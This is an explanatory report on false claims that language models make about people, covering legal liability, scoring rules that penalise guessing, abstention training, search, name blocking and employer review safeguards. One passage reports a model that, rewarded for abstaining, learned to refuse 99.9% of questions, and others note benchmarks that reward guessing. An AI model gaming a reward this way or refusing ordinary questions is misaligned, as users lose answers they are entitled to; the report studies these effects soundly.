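Regulators also disagree about whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models do not. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, concluded later that year that it depends on the model. If a model contains no personal data, the right to correction would apply only to its answers, and filtering them might be enough to comply.

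### Can a firm that only uses a model be liable?

A company that repeats a defamatory statement is generally as responsible for it as the original author. If a recruitment agency sends an employer a profile with an invented conviction, the agency has published the claim, even though a model wrote it. The agency may have a defence, because many US states protect statements, such as job references, made in good faith to someone with a legitimate interest in them. The agency can lose that protection if it had reason to doubt the claim and sent it anyway.

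A company can also be responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The case was about misleading advice, not defamation, but it suggests that a firm cannot easily shift the blame to its software. Vetrugno argues that the German rulings support the same conclusion for any company that uses a generative system to communicate with the public. Pfitzer advises such companies to set up a working process for checking and deleting false claims about people.

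An employer that reads a false summary and rejects the applicant, without passing the summary on, has not published the statement, so an American applicant would usually have to sue whoever supplied it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act may help if an outside company compiled the summary. In the EU, an employer that uses personal data to choose between applicants normally has to comply with the GDPR's accuracy rule itself, whichever model it bought.

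Contracts also shift some of the responsibility to the user. OpenAI's terms of service, which AEI quotes, state that customers "must evaluate Output for accuracy". This term does not bind the person the output describes, who never agreed to it. But it could make it hard for an employer or bank that acted on an unchecked claim to recover its losses from OpenAI.

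## What reduces these errors, and at what cost?

OpenAI's terms leave customers to check ChatGPT's answers for accuracy, which is slow when a model describes thousands of people. Developers can reduce that work by training models to abstain, giving them documents to answer from, or blocking certain output. Employers and banks can add their own safeguards. Each remedy has a drawback, usually that the model gives fewer true answers or saves less time.

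### Making a wrong answer cost more than "I don't know"

To remove the reward for guessing that most tests offer, Kalai and colleagues proposed a different scoring rule in their 2025 paper. Each question comes with a confidence target, *t*, and the prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is

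*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 80% sure gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. At 60%, it loses an average of 0.6 points, so it should abstain.

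A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, which is the rule behind the net score. Targets of 0.9 and 0.99 give penalties of 9 and 99. An employer would choose 0.99 if they thought falsely reporting a conviction did 99 times as much harm as a true statement did good.

Some school and university entrance exams have penalised wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Many hallucination tests do too, but few state the size of the penalty in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues argue that they should. When the penalty is unstated, a model that guesses readily scores best if it is small, and a model that often declines to answer scores best if it is large, so no single model is best. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can adapt to each size. They also want mainstream benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, to include stated penalties, because a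 few specialised hallucination tests cannot outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

The rule works only as well as the model can judge how likely it is to be right. With a confidence target of 0.75, a model that is right 60% of the time but behaves as if it were 90% sure would answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

### Training models to follow the rule

Developers can use the same rule as a reward in training. Wu and colleagues tried this with targets that varied from question to question, but their model made about as many errors whatever the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a routine step in the training method.

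In that method, the model replies to each question several times, and training strengthens the replies that score above the group's average. The software subtracts the average from each score and divides by the spread of the scores. Suppose half of the replies are wrong and half are abstentions. Wrong replies score −3 at a target of 0.75 and −9 at a target of 0.9, while abstentions score 0 at both. After the division, the scores become −1 and +1 at either target, so the larger penalty has no effect on training.

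He and colleagues left out the division. The largest penalties could then dominate training and make it unstable, so the researchers gradually scaled down all the rewards at high targets. This scaling does not change the confidence at which answering becomes better than abstaining. They tested the method on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which a small model with 4 billion parameters abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target.

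The method worked much better for mathematics than for obscure facts. With all the questions pooled, a larger model with 30 billion parameters fell short of its targets by an average of only 0.1 percentage points. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, it fell short by 37 points, when a model that got every answer wrong would have fallen short by 45. The trained model abstained more often than one trained in the ordinary way, so it made fewer false claims, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable.

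This is probably because a model can often detect when a calculation is going badly, but has fewer signs of error when it has only partly learned a date. He and colleagues similarly note that errors on SimpleQA tend to reflect missing knowledge. Both models have learned few of these facts (the larger one gets 8% right when it has to answer), and today's leading models have learned far more. But even a leading model could have learned few facts about a little-known applicant.

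### What Claude Mythos 5.1 gained and lost

Developers do not always choose more caution. Claude Mythos 5.1 is a version of Anthropic's September 2026 model for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it abstained less often than Mythos 5 on the public questions of AA-Omniscience, the closed-book knowledge test. It gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones. Its net score of 57 was slightly below that of Mythos 5, but the difference was within the margin of error.

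Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model with extra safeguards for general release. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared it with Fable 5. The first two rows of the table give the firm's figures, and the other rows are derived from them.

| Measure | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Wrong answers | 22.0% | 23.8% |
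| Neither correct nor wrong | 12.6% | 9.0% |
| Net score (penalty of 1) | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

For every 1,000 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 18 more correct answers and 18 more wrong ones. The additional answers were in effect right half the time, so with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, giving them was about as good as abstaining. The conditional rate rose by nine percentage points, but the share of all questions that the model got wrong rose by less than two.

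With a penalty of 3, both models score below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would score higher. That comparison is a little unfair, because a model might abstain more if its prompt stated the heavier penalty. The two organisations' net scores differ (57 and 43), presumably because they ran the test differently, so only comparisons within one organisation's results are safe. Both found that the newer model gained nothing overall by answering more.

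Whether the change is an improvement depends on whether the user can check the answers. A programmer who can test an answer in seconds loses little from 18 extra errors and may value the 18 extra correct answers. A recruiter asking about a stranger usually can't tell the correct answers from the errors. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, the conditional rate rose for Opus 5 too, as it had for the newer Fable model, reaching 50% because Opus 5 answered more often when unsure.

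A developer can avoid this trade-off by giving the model more knowledge or better ways to check its answers. However, OpenAI does not explain what caused the large drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's factual errors or report whether the model abstained more, so outsiders cannot tell how many true statements, if any, the model now leaves out.

### Search and supplied documents

Unlike abstention, which only prevents a guess, search can supply the missing fact. Search with extra reasoning raised the share of correct facts in GPT-4o's profiles of computer scientists from zero to 92%. In the test with paired scientists, supplying accurate profiles removed nearly all the errors.

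But a search may find nothing useful, and a model trained only to produce correct answers may then make one up. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, studied this in a small model that searches Wikipedia to answer questions requiring several facts. They rewarded it for abstaining, by an amount that depended on the question. An earlier version of the model had first attempted each question several times. If it was right with probability *p*, the reward for abstaining was

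1 − *pᵞ*

where a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0. Zhang and colleagues call *γ* the "courage" factor, because a lower value makes abstaining less attractive. With *γ* = 0.2, abstaining earned about 0.37 on a question that the model got right one time in ten, and about 0.13 on one that it got right half the time. Answering therefore paid once the chance of success exceeded about 25%. The software also raised the reward if the model was abstaining too rarely and lowered it if the model was abstaining too often.

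The table shows averages over three sets of questions. The wrong answers are what remains after subtracting the other two columns.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no abstention (*γ* = 0) | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Moderate abstention (*γ* = 0.2) | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| Frequent abstention (*γ* = 1) | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |

Moving from almost no abstention to a moderate amount removed nearly seven wrong answers for each correct one lost. Moving from moderate to frequent abstention removed fewer than two for each correct one lost, because the model was giving up questions that it could often have answered. An employer might still prefer frequent abstention, since even the most cautious version got about one in four of its answers wrong.

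A reward for abstaining can also teach a model to refuse almost every question. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model from scratch with a fixed abstention reward of just 0.05, it refused 99.9% of the questions. A model rarely answers correctly early in training, so refusing every time was the easiest way to earn reward.

Another drawback, Zhang and colleagues warn, is that a model that abstains when it is likely to be wrong may refuse more questions about minority cultures and under-represented groups, because models tend to know less about them. In hiring, a model might return a full profile for one applicant and "not enough information" for another. The second result is more honest than an invented career, but it would still harm the applicant if the employer treated it as a bad sign.

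Even when the search finds documents, a model may be overconfident in the answers it draws from them. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports an average gap of about 32 percentage points between confidence and accuracy for a model that answers from retrieved text. Many of the wrong answers had a confidence above 80%, so a confidence threshold would let them through.

Links to sources help only if people can rely on them. According to Oumi's figures, about 40 in 100 of Google's AI Overviews give a correct answer with adequate support, 51 give a correct answer without it, and nine are wrong. An employer who discarded every answer without a supporting source would lose more correct answers than they kept. They would also keep any wrong answer that its source seemed to support, such as a false claim about an applicant linked to a real court report about someone with the same name.

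Searching also takes time and money, and it sends the applicant's name to another company, which a bank or employer may not be allowed to do.

### Blocking names

A developer can also stop a model from discussing someone at all. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message instead of writing the name "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery case that he had helped to expose. Turley, an American law professor, had written that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against him and a newspaper article to support it.

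OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and the company soon removed the block. It did not publish the other names or explain why each was blocked.

Such a filter matches only the letters of a name, so it blocks every Brian Hood. A different Brian Hood could not have ChatGPT polish his CV if the reply included his name, and a recruiter who asked for a summary of ten applicants could lose the whole reply because one of them had a blocked name. Anyone could also disrupt ChatGPT's work on a document by hiding a blocked name in it. These problems grow as more names are blocked, and common names affect the most people. A filter added to protect one Maria Santos would also affect thousands of other women with that name.

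The block on the name "David Mayer" was presumably meant to prevent false claims about a real person. An American-born theatre historian of that name had spent years dealing with a similar problem, caused by a security watchlist, because a wanted militant had used "David Mayer" as an alias. This led to speculation that the historian was the reason for the block, but OpenAI never confirmed it.

Since then, developers have relied more on methods that leave the name usable, such as the web search that ended ChatGPT's false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen and the warnings against confusion that Google's overviews sometimes gave in the Munich case. OpenAI also filters its training data to reduce personal information, according to the August 2026 card for GPT-5.6. This protects privacy but leaves the model with fewer facts about private people, so it prevents false claims only if the model also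 learns to abstain.

A narrower filter could block one false claim about one identified person. This would suit the German court orders, which forbid particular statements but leave Google free to mention the claimant. However, the filter would have to detect every rewording of the claim and identify from context which person an answer was about. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI still blocks any names outright.

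### What employers and banks can do

An organisation can avoid many errors by giving a model the CV, the accounts or the official record and telling it to use nothing else, instead of asking what it knows about a person. The instruction alone is not enough, since half of the CVs in Takano's experiment still contained an unsupported claim when the prompt forbade such claims. A stricter option is for software to copy the text unchanged, as Alibaba's CV reader does. Recruiters then get extracts that are less pleasant to read than a summary, but the model has little opportunity to embellish them.

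Where a summary is necessary, the organisation can require a source for each claim and have the software display the exact passage beside it. The reviewer can then compare two sentences instead of searching through a document. Software can check that the quoted passage exists, but a person still has to judge whether it supports the claim. The organisation should leave out claims without a passage or mark them as unconfirmed. Leaving claims out removes some true statements, as the figures for AI Overviews suggest, but an applicant can often supply the missing evidence.

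#### Matching people by more than a name

A supporting passage doesn't help if it describes someone else with the same name. Suppose 50 adults in a country, including the applicant, share a name, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 55 years. The chance that at least one of the other 49 was born in the same year as the applicant is about 59%, so a matching birth year is weak evidence that the passage describes the applicant. The chance that at least one of them shares the applicant's full birth date is only about 0.2%.

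News reports often give an age and a town instead of a full date of birth. If each namesake has a one-in-100 chance of living in the applicant's town, the chance that one of them matches on both birth year and town is about 0.9%. The true chances are higher, because names go in and out of fashion and families stay in the same area, which makes namesakes more alike. Checking both age and town can still rule out most mix-ups.

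The drawback is that the organisation needs those details. A bank already has them, but an employer early in hiring may not, and asking for a date of birth could expose it to complaints of age discrimination. The employer could wait until it has made a conditional offer before searching for anything that requires a match. If the source lacks these details, the safest course is to treat the report as unmatched and keep it out of the person's file.

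#### Showing people their own records

People can often spot in seconds an error about themselves that would take a stranger hours to find. An employer could show each applicant the model's summary and ask for corrections before anyone uses it. This adds a few days to hiring, and some companies will not want to reveal how they assess people.

Applicants' corrections work best against damaging falsehoods, because applicants have an interest in the outcome. They will readily dispute an invented dismissal, but some will keep quiet about an invented certificate and a few will dispute a true conviction, so their corrections still need evidence. The law may forbid a bank to tell a customer that it suspects them of financial crime. The bank can still ask any customer to confirm neutral facts, such as past addresses and directorships, which are often enough to separate two people with the same name.

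#### Do human reviewers catch fluent errors?

Most organisations rely on human review as the final safeguard, but the evidence for it is discouraging. The errors that Takano's reviewer missed were mostly plausible additions, not invented identities, which suggests that people notice errors mainly when they look odd.

That was one person's work, but larger studies had similar results. Google DeepMind's comparison of SAFE with paid annotators implies that the annotators misjudged about one claim in five, and the unaided specialists in the study by Huang and colleagues did worse. None of these studies tested recruiters or bank staff on claims about real applicants, where some checks, such as comparing two dates, are easier than judging a research finding.

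People did much better when they gathered the facts themselves, as the experts who researched computer scientists did. An employer could have the reviewer note the important facts, such as degrees, employers and dates, from the original documents before seeing the model's version. Software could then highlight any differences, so the reviewer wouldn't have to search fluent text for errors.

Those experts took about 18 minutes per person, or 300 hours for 1,000 applicants. Most employers would want to check only a shortlist of perhaps 50, which would take 15 hours. But an applicant whom the model has falsely described as unqualified will never reach the shortlist, so these checks would miss the most harmful errors. Checking a random sample of 50 rejected applicants would take another 15 hours. It would show the employer roughly how often the model's mistakes kept people from getting an interview,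 though it would not find everyone affected.

Two safeguards can catch fewer errors than one if the second checks only what the first flags. Suppose a detector flags 72% of the false claims, and a reviewer who checks only the flagged claims recognises 59% of those errors, the share that Takano's reviewer caught. Together they catch about 42% of the false claims, whereas the reviewer would catch 59% by reading everything equally carefully. The detector saves time, but it can raise the number of errors caught only if the reviewer uses that time to check each flagged claim against an original record.
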